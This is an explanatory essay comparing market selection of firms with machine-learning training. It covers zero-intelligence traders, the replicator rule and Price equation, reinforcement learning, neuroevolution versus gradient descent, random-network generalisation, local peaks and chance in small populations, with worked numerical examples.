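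The random traders' efficiency depends on being able to keep drawing new prices. If the four traders named one price each and had to stick to it, more than half the time they would make no trade, and the average gain would fall to 40 per cent of the maximum. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* examines this change in the full model. Without repeated draws, the ban on losses no longer ensures efficiency, and learning improves the result sharply, whereas with repeated draws learning makes it slightly worse. The random traders could make unlimited bad offers without penalty, which many real traders cannot do.

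Whether the ban belongs to the market at all is also debatable. Sunder considers it almost indistinguishable from the budget and settlement rules that markets impose. But an exchange that can check whether Bob has £9 in his account has no way to verify that the ticket is worth £9 to him. To obey the ban, Bob must know what the ticket is worth to him and refuse to pay more. Sunder grants that his traders need the judgement to avoid losses, which is far less than maximisation requires but a little more than the name "zero intelligence" suggests.

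Bankruptcy might enforce the ban among professional dealers over time, which would be a form of selection, but in the experiment the programmers enforced it from the first bid.

### What was near-optimal and what was not

The 99 per cent refers to allocative efficiency, the total gains from trade as a share of the largest total possible. This measure doesn't depend on who receives the gains. If Ann pays Cara £3 for the ticket, Ann gains £7 and Cara £1. If she pays £9, Ann gains £1 and Cara £7. Either way the total is £8 and efficiency is 100 per cent.

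Gode and Sunder therefore also measured profit dispersion, the typical gap between what traders earned and what they would have earned at the equilibrium price. They calculated it by squaring each trader's gap, averaging the squares and taking the square root. In the ticket market, any price between £5 and £7 is an equilibrium. If we take £6 as the benchmark, a sale at £3 gives Ann £3 more than her equilibrium profit and Cara £3 less, while Bob and Dan earn nothing, as they would at equilibrium. The dispersion is about £2.12, even though efficiency is perfect.

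By this measure, the constrained programs did much better than the unconstrained ones. But only the students' profits moved closer to equilibrium from one trading day to the next, and the trend was weak. Ladley reports the suggestion that the students improved because of memory or strategy, since the programs had neither.

No program earned as much as it could have, either. If Cara were alone with Ann and both chose prices at random, Cara would gain £4 on average. If she instead asked for £9 every time and waited for Ann to bid that much by chance, she would gain £7. Their combined gain would still be £8. Selection on individual profit would favour this strategy, but the combined gain would not rise as the strategy spread. It could even fall, because if Ann also learned to hold out for a good price, the two might never trade.

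### Prices depend on the shape of supply and demand

Brewer, Huang and colleagues (1999), in *On the Behavioral Foundations of the Law of Supply and Demand*, note that Gode and Sunder emphasise efficiency more than price convergence. The claim about prices has turned out to be the weaker of the two.

In 1997 Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten rebuilt the simulation and tried other patterns of supply and demand. Ladley reports that markets of random traders matched human markets well when supply and demand were roughly symmetrical, as in the original experiment, but matched them less well as the asymmetry increased.

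Suppose ten buyers each value a ticket at £10, and twenty sellers each have a cost of £2. The equilibrium price is £2, because at any higher price a seller without a customer has a reason to undercut the others. But random sellers do not undercut anyone on purpose. When a single random bid and a single random ask cross, the average price is £6. Several sellers making offers at once would lower that average somewhat, but never to £2. Given enough time, all ten buyers still get a ticket and the market achieves its maximum gain of £80. A market can therefore be perfectly efficient with prices far from equilibrium, and Kirzner's question about how prices reach equilibrium remains open for lopsided markets.

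Cliff and Bruten replaced the random traders with ones that could learn a little. Each trader kept a target profit margin and adjusted it after every bid, ask or trade it observed. These traders behaved like people under a wider range of conditions, including some in which the random traders' prices failed to converge. But because they learn, it is harder to tell how much of the result is due to the market's rules.

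Random traders can still account for much of what happens in real exchanges. Ladley describes a model by Farmer and colleagues in which orders arrive at random, at rates estimated from London Stock Exchange data. The model explained 96 per cent of the variance in the spread (the gap between the best bid and the best ask) and 76 per cent of the variance in how much prices move.

### What would count as evidence of selection

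Sunder writes that his traders had "no maximization, no memory, no learning, no natural selection, and no arbitrage". Near-optimal totals can therefore arise without the process Alchian described, and an efficient market is not by itself evidence that competition has weeded out bad traders. Supporting that claim requires a result that random traders under the same rules would not produce. If a double auction between language models reached 99 per cent efficiency, for example, we would learn little about the models unless random bidders did clearly worse in the same auction.

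The experiment does not count against Alchian either, because it took every seller's cost as given. If the cheapest bakery makes a loaf for £1.80, it can sell its bread through a well-designed auction, but the auction will not give it a way to make the loaf for £1.20. Evidence for selection has to show cheaper methods spreading over time because the firms that use them grow or other firms copy them.

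## The mathematics that market selection and training share

A cheaper method spreads when the firms that use it grow faster than the rest, and a one-line formula gives the speed. Biologists use the same formula for genes. It also has the form of Bayes' rule for updating beliefs on evidence, and it describes the average behaviour of a simple way of learning from rewards. Gradient descent is related but differs importantly in that it computes which changes will help before making them.

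### The replicator rule

Suppose an industry starts with 100 firms of each of three types. In each round, type A's numbers stay the same, type B's grow by 2 per cent and type C's by 5 per cent, so their fitnesses are 1.00, 1.02 and 1.05. After one round there are 100, 102 and 105 firms. Type C now makes up 105 of the 307 firms, or 34.2 per cent, up from 33.3 per cent.

We get the same figure by comparing C's fitness with the average, which is 1.0233 in the first round. One-third times 1.05, divided by 1.0233, is 34.2 per cent. For any type,

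new share = old share × fitness ÷ average fitness

This is the replicator rule. A type gains share if its fitness is above average and loses share if it is below. Type B's numbers keep growing, but it loses share from the start because the industry as a whole is growing faster, by 2.33 per cent.

The average is the same for every type, so it cancels out when we compare two of them. Over 50 rounds, A's numbers are multiplied by 1, B's by 1.02⁵⁰ (about 2.7) and C's by 1.05⁵⁰ (about 11.5). The final shares are in those proportions.

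| Rounds | Type A | Type B | Type C | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.023 |
| 10 | 26% | 32% | 42% | 1.028 |
| 50 | 7% | 18% | 76% | 1.041 |
| 100 | 1% | 5% | 94% | 1.048 |

Suppose a type D would grow by 20 per cent a round, but no firm has tried it. Its share is zero, and zero multiplied by any fitness is still zero. The rule only changes the proportions of types that already exist, so the industry converges on type C, the best method any firm has tried.

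In principle, if one firm in a million were of type D, that type would catch up with C after about 95 rounds. If it started ten times rarer, it would need only about 17 more rounds. But a lone firm may also close through bad luck, which the rule leaves out.

### How fast the average improves

After one round, each type's share is its old share times its fitness, divided by the average fitness. The new average fitness is therefore the average of the squared fitnesses divided by the old average. Subtracting the old average gives

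rise in average fitness = variance of fitness ÷ average fitness

where the variance is the average squared distance from the mean. In the first round of the example, the variance is 0.00042 and the average fitness rises by 0.00041.

Selection therefore depends on differences between firms and gradually removes them. When nearly every firm is of type C, the variance is close to zero and improvement stops, even if an untried method would be much better.

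This result assumes that each type's fitness stays the same, which often isn't true in a market. If a town buys the same number of loaves every year, average growth in sales is zero whatever mix of bakeries it has, so average fitness, measured by sales, stays at 1 even if customers move to the better bakeries. Balduzzi, Czarnecki and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth Markets*, model firms that each adjust in whatever direction raises their own profit, and find that the market as a whole does not optimise any single function.

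Economists also want to know how selection changes traits other than fitness, such as costs or the size of the workforce. The Price equation, which takes its name from the geneticist George Price, covers any trait that we can measure:

change in average trait = (covariance of fitness and trait + average of fitness × change in trait) ÷ average fitness

Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. If the trait is fitness and each type stays the same, the covariance is the variance of fitness, and the equation reduces to the earlier result.

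Suppose bakeries of types A, B and C employ ten, eight and six workers. Fitness and crew size then have a covariance of −0.033, and the average crew shrinks by about 0.033 workers in the first round. After 50 rounds, the average crew has fallen from 8 to 6.6 workers. The equation does not require small crews to cause the growth. If all the type C bakeries happened to have blue doors, blue doors would spread equally fast.

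The other term covers changes in the trait as it passes from one round to the next. Suppose type C bakeries copy their methods imperfectly when they open new shops, so that their average crew grows by a tenth of a worker each round. That adds about 0.034 to the average across the industry, which slightly more than cancels the effect of selection. The average crew then grows even though firms with small crews do best, which shows why the argument from selection needs the premise of inheritance.

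The essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* argues that inheritance is weak in markets. Companies vary and go out of business, but they have no equivalent of DNA to copy, so a new division may be quite unlike the company that set it up. The essay points to the large and lasting differences in efficiency between firms, which faithful copying should have removed. A trained network, by contrast, is a list of numbers that a computer can copy exactly, so inheritance is a safer assumption in machine learning than in markets.

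### The same rule for beliefs and for rewards

Bayes's theorem tells us how to revise the probability of a hypothesis when new evidence arrives:

new probability = old probability × likelihood ÷ average likelihood

In Bayes' rule, the likelihood is the probability that the hypothesis gave to the evidence. If we replace "probability" with "share" and "likelihood" with "fitness", Bayes' rule becomes the replicator rule.

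Suppose three forecasters put the chance of rain at 20, 50 and 80 per cent, and at first we trust them equally. If it rains, Bayes's theorem changes their probabilities of being right from a third each to 13, 33 and 53 per cent. Now suppose the forecasters start with equal amounts of money and bet all of it, staking 20, 50 and 80 per cent on rain and the rest on dry weather. They divide the pot in proportion to their stakes on the correct outcome, so after rain they hold the same 13, 33 and 53 per cent of the money. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* credits the statistician Cosma Shalizi with pointing out such parallels, in which a trader's starting wealth plays the same role as the initial probability of a hypothesis or the frequency of a gene.

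The missing type D has a counterpart here too, because no evidence can raise the probability of a hypothesis that starts at zero. But the parallel is only formal and doesn't mean that markets discover the truth. The bets worked like Bayes's theorem because each forecaster's money grew in proportion to the probability she had given to rain. A firm's growth depends on many other things, such as cheap loans or a good location, and selection will favour those as well.

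The rule also describes a simple kind of reinforcement learning. A program might choose at random among three replies, each with a starting probability of one-third. Users like the replies 20, 50 and 80 per cent of the time. Whenever a user likes a reply, the program moves that reply's probability a tenth of the way towards 1 and reduces the others by a tenth. If a user likes the 80 per cent reply first, its probability rises from 33 to 40 per cent, and the other two fall to 30 per cent each.

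Any of the replies can gain in a given attempt, but the better ones gain more often. If we add up the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely they are, the average change is

step size × probability × (success rate − average success rate)

The best reply's probability rises by an average of 0.1 × ⅓ × (0.8 − 0.5), or one percentage point, per attempt. The worst reply's probability falls by one point on average, and the middle one's stays level. For small steps, this average change follows the replicator rule, with each reply's probability as its share. The economists Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin established the connection in 1997. A single learner can stray from the average, however, because an early run of luck may strengthen a poor reply.

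Methods that train neural networks on rewards are close to this rule but usually do not match it exactly. In a common version, the program keeps an adjustable score for each reply and turns the scores into probabilities. Gradient-based training raises a good reply's score in proportion to how often the program gives that reply. Under the replicator rule, a good reply with a probability of one in a thousand grows by the same percentage per round as an equally good common one, but under the gradient rule it starts far more slowly.

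### Blind changes and aimed changes

In natural selection, a mutation's usefulness does not make it more likely to occur. Gradient descent, by contrast, computes each change to reduce the loss. It can also reach weights that no candidate has ever had, which the replicator rule cannot do.

Mutation followed by selection can still move in the same direction. The earlier example of gradient descent had one weight *w* and a loss of (*w* − 3)², so at *w* = 0 the loss is 9 and its slope is −6. Now suppose that a program changes the weight at random by a small amount *s*, up or down. It always keeps a change that lowers the loss. If the change raises the loss, the program keeps it with a probability slightly below 1, which falls as the damage gets worse. For small changes, that probability is about 1 − β × slope × *s*, where the slope is taken as positive and β sets how strict the program is. The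 average movement towards lower loss is then

½*s* − ½*s* × (1 − β × slope × *s*) = ½β*s*² × slope

This is the formula for gradient descent with a step size of ½β*s*², although nobody has calculated a slope. With *s* = 0.01 and β = 1, the weight moves by 0.0003 per trial on average.

*Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) proves that training a network with any number of weights by mutation and selection is equivalent to gradient descent plus random noise, as long as the mutations are very small. If the program rejects every harmful mutation, the network still moves down the slope on average, but its speed no longer depends on how steep the slope is. The proof requires only one network, which mutates and sometimes reverts, rather than a population.

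They tested this on small networks that learned to reproduce a sine wave. One had eight hidden layers and 7,489 weights. Single runs of mutation scattered around the path of gradient descent, but the average of 100 runs gave almost exactly the same weights. In another test, which sometimes accepted harmful mutations, single runs looked little like gradient descent, and only the average of 1,000 runs matched it. With larger mutations the two no longer match, although a network may still learn. With very large mutations, learning takes impractically long.

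Alchian's owner who learns by trial and error resembles the single network. If she makes one small random change to her recipe each week and undoes it when profits fall, she will tend to move in the direction she would have chosen by marginal calculation. This supports as-if optimisation of a limited kind, since both she and gradient descent may stop at a local optimum. But an industry has only one history, so nobody can average its outcome over 1,000 runs.

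Blind search is also far slower when there are many weights, because most of each random change is at right angles to the gradient. We can work out from Whitelam and colleagues' formulas that if the program rejects harmful mutations, its average progress down the gradient per trial is about 1/√(2π*N*) of the mutation's length, where *N* is the number of weights. That is 1/217 for their network of 7,489 weights and about 1/79,000 for a model with a billion. A computer can calculate the whole gradient with only a few times the computation needed to measure the loss once. Movement at right angles to the gradient may do no harm if most weights hardly affect the task, so we can't tell from the number of weights alone how well random changes would work for a large language model.

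Evolution strategies recover some of the missing information about direction by comparing many random changes before moving the weights. In the one-weight example, a program could try *w* = 0.1 and *w* = −0.1, which give losses of 8.41 and 9.61. Dividing the difference in loss by the difference in *w* gives −6, the exact slope. With many weights, the program makes many altered copies of the network, measures each one's performance, and moves the weights towards the alterations that scored well. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes a 2017 system by Salimans and colleagues that did this with thousands of networks playing Atari games.

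### Tracing a result to its cause

Learning methods also differ in how much information they get from each result. The essay describes a hypothetical business owner who makes millions of decisions and whose only feedback is whether the business goes bankrupt, so she can't tell which decisions mattered. Selection over many companies can still work, because good decisions will be more common among the survivors, but it is slow and wasteful.

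Ordinary reinforcement learning does somewhat better. In an example the essay takes from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, a network plays 100 games of Pong, with 200 moves in each, and wins 12. Training makes all 2,400 moves in the winning games more likely and all 17,600 moves in the losing games less likely. This wrongly makes many good moves less likely, but over thousands of games the errors tend to cancel out. The gradient then shows how each weight contributed to each move. In the comparison by Salimans and colleagues, methods of this kind needed between a third and a tenth as many samples as the evolution strategy, and fewer still on harder problems.

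A system that also learns a model of its surroundings can trace how each action affects the result. The essay reports that one such system, PILCO, learned to balance a pole on a cart in as few as ten attempts, while standard methods may struggle to do so in 10,000. But PILCO needs too much computation to run on much harder problems. This faster learning also depends on the model being right, whereas bankruptcy removes a failing firm even if nobody knows why it failed.

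### Frank's common law

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, fits selection and gradient descent into one formula:

change = metric × force + bias + noise

The force is the slope of performance, and the metric sets how far a given force moves the system. Bias covers changes that do not come from current performance, such as momentum from earlier steps.

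For selection, the formula follows from the Price equation, because a covariance equals a slope times a variance. In the bakery example, the variance of crew size is 2.67 and each extra worker is associated with a drop of 0.0122 in relative fitness. Multiplying the two gives the same fall of 0.033 workers as before. The slope is the force and the variance is the metric. In gradient descent, the force is the slope of the loss with its sign reversed, and the step size takes the place of the variance. As a population's members become more alike, the slope measured across the population approaches the gradient at a single point.

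Frank says that the law is a way of dividing up change and not an empirical hypothesis, so it cannot be used to predict that a market will behave like a training run. But it does show where the two differ. An industry's metric is the variety that its firms happen to have, so it shrinks to zero as they become alike. In gradient descent, a programmer sets the step size, and the weights can keep moving even with only one network.

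### Selection, inherited learning and search

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares how quickly different mechanisms recover from a change in the environment. In its model, every individual chooses one of two actions. Only one action succeeds in each generation, and individuals who chose the other leave no offspring. If the first action succeeds 60 per cent of the time, the lineage that grows fastest in the long run is one in which 60 per cent of members choose it. A lineage that always chose the first action would die out the first time the other one succeeded.

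A lineage with the wrong proportions grows more slowly. Its loss per generation, in the logarithm of its size, equals a KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only if they are equal. If an action succeeds with probability *p* and a fraction *f* of the lineage chooses it, the loss is

*p* log(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*))

When *p* is 0.6 and *f* is 0.4, this comes to 0.081, so the ideal lineage gains on the other by about 8 per cent per generation.

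In the simulations, the probability of success for the first action suddenly rises from 40 to 60 per cent. One individual in 10,000 already belongs to a lineage with the new ideal proportions, and the rest still have the old ones. Under Darwinian adaptation, lineages never change their behaviour, and the replicator rule changes only their shares of the population. Under Lamarckian adaptation, the old lineage also learns. In each generation it closes a tenth of the remaining gap between its proportions and the new ideal, and passes on the improvement. Under agent-directed adaptation, the old lineage first tries one or more variants, each closing a random fraction of the gap, up to a half. It keeps the best and then learns as before.

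| Generations needed to cut the loss to | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | 125 | 145 | 160 |
| Lamarckian | 11 | 22 | 33 |
| Agent-directed, one variant | 3.4 | 6.2 | 9.0 |
| Agent-directed, ten variants | 2.0 | 3.9 | 5.2 |

Most of the Darwinian delay occurs because the good lineage starts out rare, and it needs about 114 generations to grow from one in 10,000 to half the population. If nobody had the new behaviour at the start, the learners would hardly be affected, but Darwinian adaptation would never happen because the model leaves out mutation.

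Lo and Zhao prove that this ranking holds in the long run if learning is fast enough. Here, learning must close more than 7.8 per cent of the gap per generation. At 5 per cent, selection would eventually reduce the loss faster, but learning alone would cut it to 1 per cent in about 45 generations, long before the rare lineage had spread.

The result depends heavily on Lo and Zhao's stated assumption that every act of learning and every variant moves towards the right answer. In the model, an outside evaluator also identifies the best variant. The learners are quick because the model builds in a direction that Darwinian lineages lack. This fits gradient descent, which computes a direction that lowers the loss and passes on all its progress to the next step. It fits a bakery less well, because an owner can easily learn the wrong lesson from a good year.

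In another version of the model, learning and evaluation both aim at the wrong target. More variants then bring the lineage to that target sooner but do not make it more correct. Selection can still correct the population if some individuals have the right behaviour, but it does so slowly. If the target were 55 per cent when the ideal is 60, the correct lineage would gain only about 0.5 per cent per generation.

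Recent AI systems combine blind and aimed search. Lo and Zhao describe FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, in which AI proposes changes to programs, tests them and builds on those that succeed. In the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), AI agents rewrite their own code and keep the changes that work. The tests act as selection, but a trained model writes the variants, so they are not random mutations.

### Networks drawn at random

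The closest machine counterpart of Alchian's travellers is an untrained network. A program sets all the network's weights at random and discards it unless it gets every training example right. *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) tested this guess-and-check method and found that, with very few training examples, the surviving networks did about as well on new examples as networks trained by stochastic gradient descent.

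One of the tests, in the slides for their 2023 conference talk, used 16 images of handwritten digits of two kinds. If a random network's answers were like coin tosses, about one network in 65,000 would get all 16 right. But such a network would do no better than chance on new digits, because a lucky run of tosses doesn't change the odds of the next one. The networks that got all 16 right did much better than chance on new digits, so their answers must have followed some pattern from the start.

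*Neural Redshift* (2024) attributes this to how standard networks are built. Even with random weights, these networks tend to compute simple functions, and a simple function that fits the training examples will often fit similar new ones. The result held with a different loss function but disappeared with a network designed to lack this bias. As with Gode and Sunder's random traders, limits on what the candidates can do account for much of the success. Selection finds a good network only because the design makes good networks common among those that fit the training examples.

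Peleg and Hein (2024) questioned whether guessing matches training. They argued that the way earlier experiments set the initial weights and scaled the loss had distorted the comparison. In their tests, guess-and-check did worse than gradient descent, especially in networks with more units in each layer.

In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025), Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that both outcomes are possible. They studied a simplified problem in which a product of matrices stands in for a network and has to recover a hidden matrix from a few measurements. As the layers get wider, guess-and-check gets worse, until the networks that pass the check do no better on new measurements than one drawn without looking at the data. In one version of the problem, adding layers has the opposite effect, and the networks that pass become nearly perfect. Gradient descent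 did well throughout their experiments.

The amount of data matters too. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, noticed that Peleg and Hein had used at most 32 training images, while a study whose results favoured random networks had used many more. Random guessing almost never finds a network that fits a large training set, so they used a method from statistical physics to estimate how many of the possible networks reach each level of accuracy on the training images and on new ones. Their networks had between 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. Gradient descent's advantage over a typical random network that fitted the data generally shrank as the training set grew from 30 to 600 images.

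*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why random networks can do well. If a small network explains the data, a large one can reproduce it with an enormous number of parameter settings. With enough data, these good settings far outnumber the bad ones that also fit the data. The bound on the error grows with the size of both networks and is inversely proportional to the number of training examples. A version of the result holds even when some training labels are wrong.

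Madhow and Wang note that guess-and-check is infeasible. With 600 images and ten possible answers, a network that answered at random would get them all right about once in 10⁶⁰⁰ attempts. The bias towards simple functions improves those odds, but guess-and-check is still impractical beyond a few dozen examples. Gradient descent reaches a network that fits because it can improve one that doesn't yet fit, whereas guess-and-check discards it and starts again.

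## How close to the best option selection can get

A search that improves on what it has is faster than guessing, but it can end far from the best option. It may reach a point where every small change makes things worse, or it may need more steps than it can complete. Even a good method can be lost through careless copying or bad luck.

### Local peaks

Biologists since Sewall Wright have pictured the candidates as places in a landscape, where neighbouring places differ in one respect and height stands for fitness. A population that moves only uphill ends on a local peak, a place with no higher neighbour, as Alchian's near-sighted grasshopper did on its rock.

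Local peaks arise when the value of one change depends on another, which biologists call epistasis. Imagine a bakery that earns £100 a day. A hotter oven would burn the current dough, and a wetter dough would not bake in the current oven, so either change alone would cut earnings to £80. Both together would raise them to £150. An owner who tries one change at a time, and undoes whatever loses money, will stay at £100. If at least one of the changes had raised earnings by itself, she would have kept it and could then have reached £150 by adding the other.

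Variety among firms helps only up to a point. If one bakery in a hundred tries each change, independently of the others, one in 10,000 will try two particular changes together, and only one in ten billion will try five. An industry can therefore run many experiments and still miss every method that needs several changes at once.

*Design of a dynamic model of genes with multiple autonomous regulatory modules* (2009) gives the pessimistic view that populations on a rugged fitness landscape have little hope of reaching the highest peak, because they typically get stuck on a local peak that deep valleys separate from the others. Very large neural networks, by contrast, usually reach a low loss on their training examples, although researchers once expected them to get stuck in local minima of the loss.

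Part of the explanation may be that a large network can move in so many directions. Training can get stuck at a point where the slope is zero only if the loss curves upwards in every direction. If each direction were equally likely to curve up or down, a flat point in a network with 100 weights would be a true minimum about once in 10³⁰ cases. At nearly all other flat points, the loss would fall in at least one direction. Similarly, a baker who cannot afford to switch from bread to cakes might not have to choose between them if a neighbour let her sell a few cakes on commission.

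The coin-toss assumption is too simple, because the curvatures in a real network depend on one another. A more careful version of the argument, borrowed from the physics of disordered materials, is that upward curves become more common as the loss falls, so minima tend to have a loss close to the lowest possible. Researchers dispute how well this describes real networks. Mathematicians have proved that gradient descent brings the training loss of a wide enough network close to zero, but the proofs typically require far wider layers than practical networks have. Small networks can have bad local minima. A low training loss also doesn't guarantee that a network is the best available at anything else.

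Reinforcement learning has a further problem, because the system learns only from what it tries. Consider a program that makes two choices in a row, each between a familiar move and a new one. Two familiar moves earn 3 points, two new moves earn 10, and one of each earns nothing. If the program picks the new move with probability *p* each time, its average reward is

10*p*² + 3(1 − *p*)²

This increases with *p* only when *p* is above 3/13, or about 23 per cent. A program that starts with *p* at 20 per cent will, on average, learn to stick to the familiar moves and earn 3. Training has a related difficulty when successes are rare. If a language model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a batch of sixteen attempts has a 98 per cent chance of containing no success for training to reinforce.

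### Routes that are too long

A landscape with a single peak has no traps, since an uphill step is always available until the search reaches the top. But getting there may take an enormous number of steps.

Suppose a bakery owner chooses whether to bake at night, deliver, and use rye flour. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the eight combinations, from least to most profitable, are 000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101 and 100. Each differs from the next in one choice, so the owner can improve any combination except 100 by changing one choice, and 100 is the only peak. If she starts at 000 and always makes the one-choice change that improves profit least, she passes through all eight. With 30 choices arranged on the same pattern, she would need more than a billion steps.

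A bolder owner, who always made the largest improvement, would go from 000 to 100 in one step. But *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (2026) reports that in 2019 Artem Kaznatcheev constructed single-peaked landscapes on which such a greedy walk cannot reach the peak in polynomial time. This means the number of steps grows faster than any fixed power of the number of choices. One example of such growth is two to the power of the number of choices, which for 30 choices is about a billion, while the square is 900 and the cube 27,000.

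In these landscapes, whether a change helps or hurts can depend on the other choices, but no two changes are like those to the oven and the dough, which hurt separately and help together. The usual remedies for local peaks, such as occasionally accepting a change for the worse, are therefore irrelevant.

The result describes the worst case, and nobody knows how common such landscapes are in industry or nature. *Representing fitness landscapes by valued constraints* (2019) identifies an easier class. Two choices are linked if one can reverse the effect of the other. When the links branch like a tree, without loops, any series of improvements reaches a local peak in a small number of moves. In a bakery, the oven might affect the choice of dough, and the dough the choice of flour, without the flour affecting the choice of oven. Many small businesses may be close to this, though a large firm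 in which pricing, staffing and design all affect one another probably is not.

On the hard landscapes, a population can keep improving indefinitely without reaching a peak, which *Representing fitness landscapes by valued constraints* calls open-ended evolution. A population that keeps improving may be near the best option or far from it, so steady improvement doesn't show that selection produces near-optimal behaviour.

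Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014), in *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, modelled populations searching for genetic sequences with a new function. On many fitness landscapes, search time grew exponentially with sequence length, even where selection favoured movement towards the target over a broad area. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* applies similar reasoning to the idea that people act well because evolution gave them mental shortcuts that take little computation. Choosing good actions is an extremely hard problem, and for three leading versions of that idea, finding the right shortcuts is also too hard to do reliably in a feasible time, so the difficulty moves from the thinker to evolution.

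Training can also be slow to reach a minimum. The loss ½(*x*² + 0.0001*y*²), for example, has one minimum, at zero. With a step size of 1, gradient descent corrects *x* in a single step but reduces *y* by only one part in 10,000, so it takes about 46,000 steps to bring *y* down to 1 per cent of its starting value. A step size above 2 would move *x* further from zero each time. Practical training methods make much faster progress by adjusting the step size for each weight. Even so, developers of large models often stop while the loss is still falling, because further progress would cost too much.

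### Winter's objection, and routines

Selection can spread a profitable action only if the firm that finds it can repeat it. Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, criticised Alchian's argument on this point. Gojon reports that Winter objected that Alchian had failed to distinguish actions from rules of action.

People can't reliably repeat or copy an action that its author doesn't understand, unless some habit or procedure produces it. For example, a bakery might make a large profit because its owner bought a year's flour in March, just before a bad harvest. If she had no reason for buying then, she doesn't know what to repeat next year, and a rival who also buys a year's flour in March has no reason to expect the same profit. Her profit allows the bakery to grow, but that growth spreads whatever rule she happens to follow, which may be a poor one.

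Winter also thought that competition works too slowly to eliminate non-maximising firms completely. The arithmetic supports his view when a better method starts out rare. If one firm in 1,000 has the method, and it gives a growth advantage of 1 per cent a year, it takes about 700 years to reach half the industry. With an advantage of 10 per cent, it takes about 70 years.

Richard Nelson and Winter answered the first objection in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). They argued that a firm's routines persist from year to year. These are the regular ways in which it orders stock, sets prices, trains staff and looks for improvements. A routine can work without anyone knowing why. New employees learn it from existing ones, and a firm can bring it to a new branch by sending people who know it. In their theory, a firm with good routines earns profits, reinvests them and grows, so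 a larger share of the industry's activity follows its routines.

Selection can then act on the routines, but only if they survive copying. A routine that lets firms grow 5 per cent faster per round will not gain share if more than about 5 per cent of the firms using it lose it each round through staff turnover or careless training. Rivals find a routine harder to copy than a firm's own branches do, because rivals can usually see what the firm sells and charges but not how it makes decisions.

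John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, is unimpressed by the models in Nelson and Winter's book. He objects that they cover only competition between firms and include details that make them hard to apply to anything else. They define equilibrium as every firm staying the same, but he finds it more natural to define it as the mix of firms staying the same. A town where ten bakeries close each year and ten similar ones open is in equilibrium only by the second definition. Nelson and Winter also rely on simulation, whereas Wentworth would like theorems that hold for a wide class of cases.

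The last criticism matters most here. A simulation can show that blind routines and reinvested profits can produce an orderly industry, but a reader cannot tell how much of the result depends on the numbers the modellers chose. Wentworth does not think any of these faults is fatal to a theory based on selection, but he thinks someone with the right mathematics still needs to develop it properly. His criticism also does not undermine the idea that firms follow routines, which can be checked by studying firms.

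Winter's objection largely does not apply to machine learning, because training changes the policy, which is a rule of action, and a computer can copy the weights exactly. The objection does apply when one model learns by imitating another's outputs, because the learner has to infer the rule from a list of actions, as the rival baker does. A system can also lose some of what it has learned, because training on a new task can overwrite weights that an old task relied on.

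### Small advantages and small populations

In the cases discussed so far, a better method has always gained ground if firms copied it faithfully. In a small population of firms it may not, because chance can outweigh a small advantage.

A model devised by the statistician Patrick Moran keeps the number of firms fixed at *N*. At each step one firm opens a copy of itself, and the copy replaces a firm picked at random. Fitter firms are proportionately more likely to be the ones that open copies. If one firm has a method with fitness *r*, and the others have a fitness of 1, the chance that its method eventually takes over the whole industry is

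(1 − 1/*r*) ÷ (1 − 1/*r*ᴺ)

If the method has no advantage, each firm is equally likely to be the ancestor of the final industry, so the chance is 1/*N*.

| Number of firms | Chance of taking over, 1% advantage | Chance of taking over, no advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.99% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.99% | 0.01% |

Among ten firms, the advantage hardly matters. A method 1 per cent worse than the others would still have a 9.6 per cent chance of taking over. Among 1,000 firms, the better method is ten times as likely to take over as a neutral one.

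Selection begins to outweigh chance when an option's advantage is roughly 1/*N*, where *N* is the size of the population. The reason does not depend on the details of the model. Chance alone takes about *N* rounds to fill a population with the descendants of one member, and in that time an advantage of *s* per round adds up to about *s* × *N*. When *s* × *N* is well below 1, chance decides the outcome before selection has a noticeable effect. For example, a country with four mobile phone networks cannot rely on selection among them to pick out a management practice worth 1 per cent.

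A large number of firms does not protect a lone innovator either. In the bottom row of the table, the better method dies out 99 times in 100, usually while only a few firms have it. About 70 firms would have to discover it independently to give it an even chance of taking over.

The simple reward learner in the last section, with its step size of one-tenth, faces the same problem. Judging by the size of its random fluctuations, it behaves roughly like a population of ten in Moran's kind of model, and in general like a population of 1 ÷ step size. If it starts by choosing evenly between two replies that users like 51 and 50 per cent of the time, it will eventually settle on one of them for good. It settles on the better one about 55 per cent of the time with a step size of one-tenth, 88 per cent of the time with one-hundredth, and almost certainly with one-thousandth.

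Designers of training can therefore reduce the effect of luck by taking smaller steps or averaging over more attempts, although both require more computing time. Nobody can do the same for an industry, because nobody sets the number of firms in it.

### What firm data show

Firms in the same industry differ widely in efficiency, whereas they would be about equally efficient if competition removed inefficient firms quickly. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *A Joint Project* (2024), produced with the Census Bureau, measures the spread in productivity within each of 86 manufacturing industries. It compares the plant a quarter of the way from the top of an industry's productivity ranking with the one a quarter of the way from the bottom.

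| Ratio in the average industry | 1987 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Output per hour worked | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Output per unit of all inputs | 1.6 | 1.7 |

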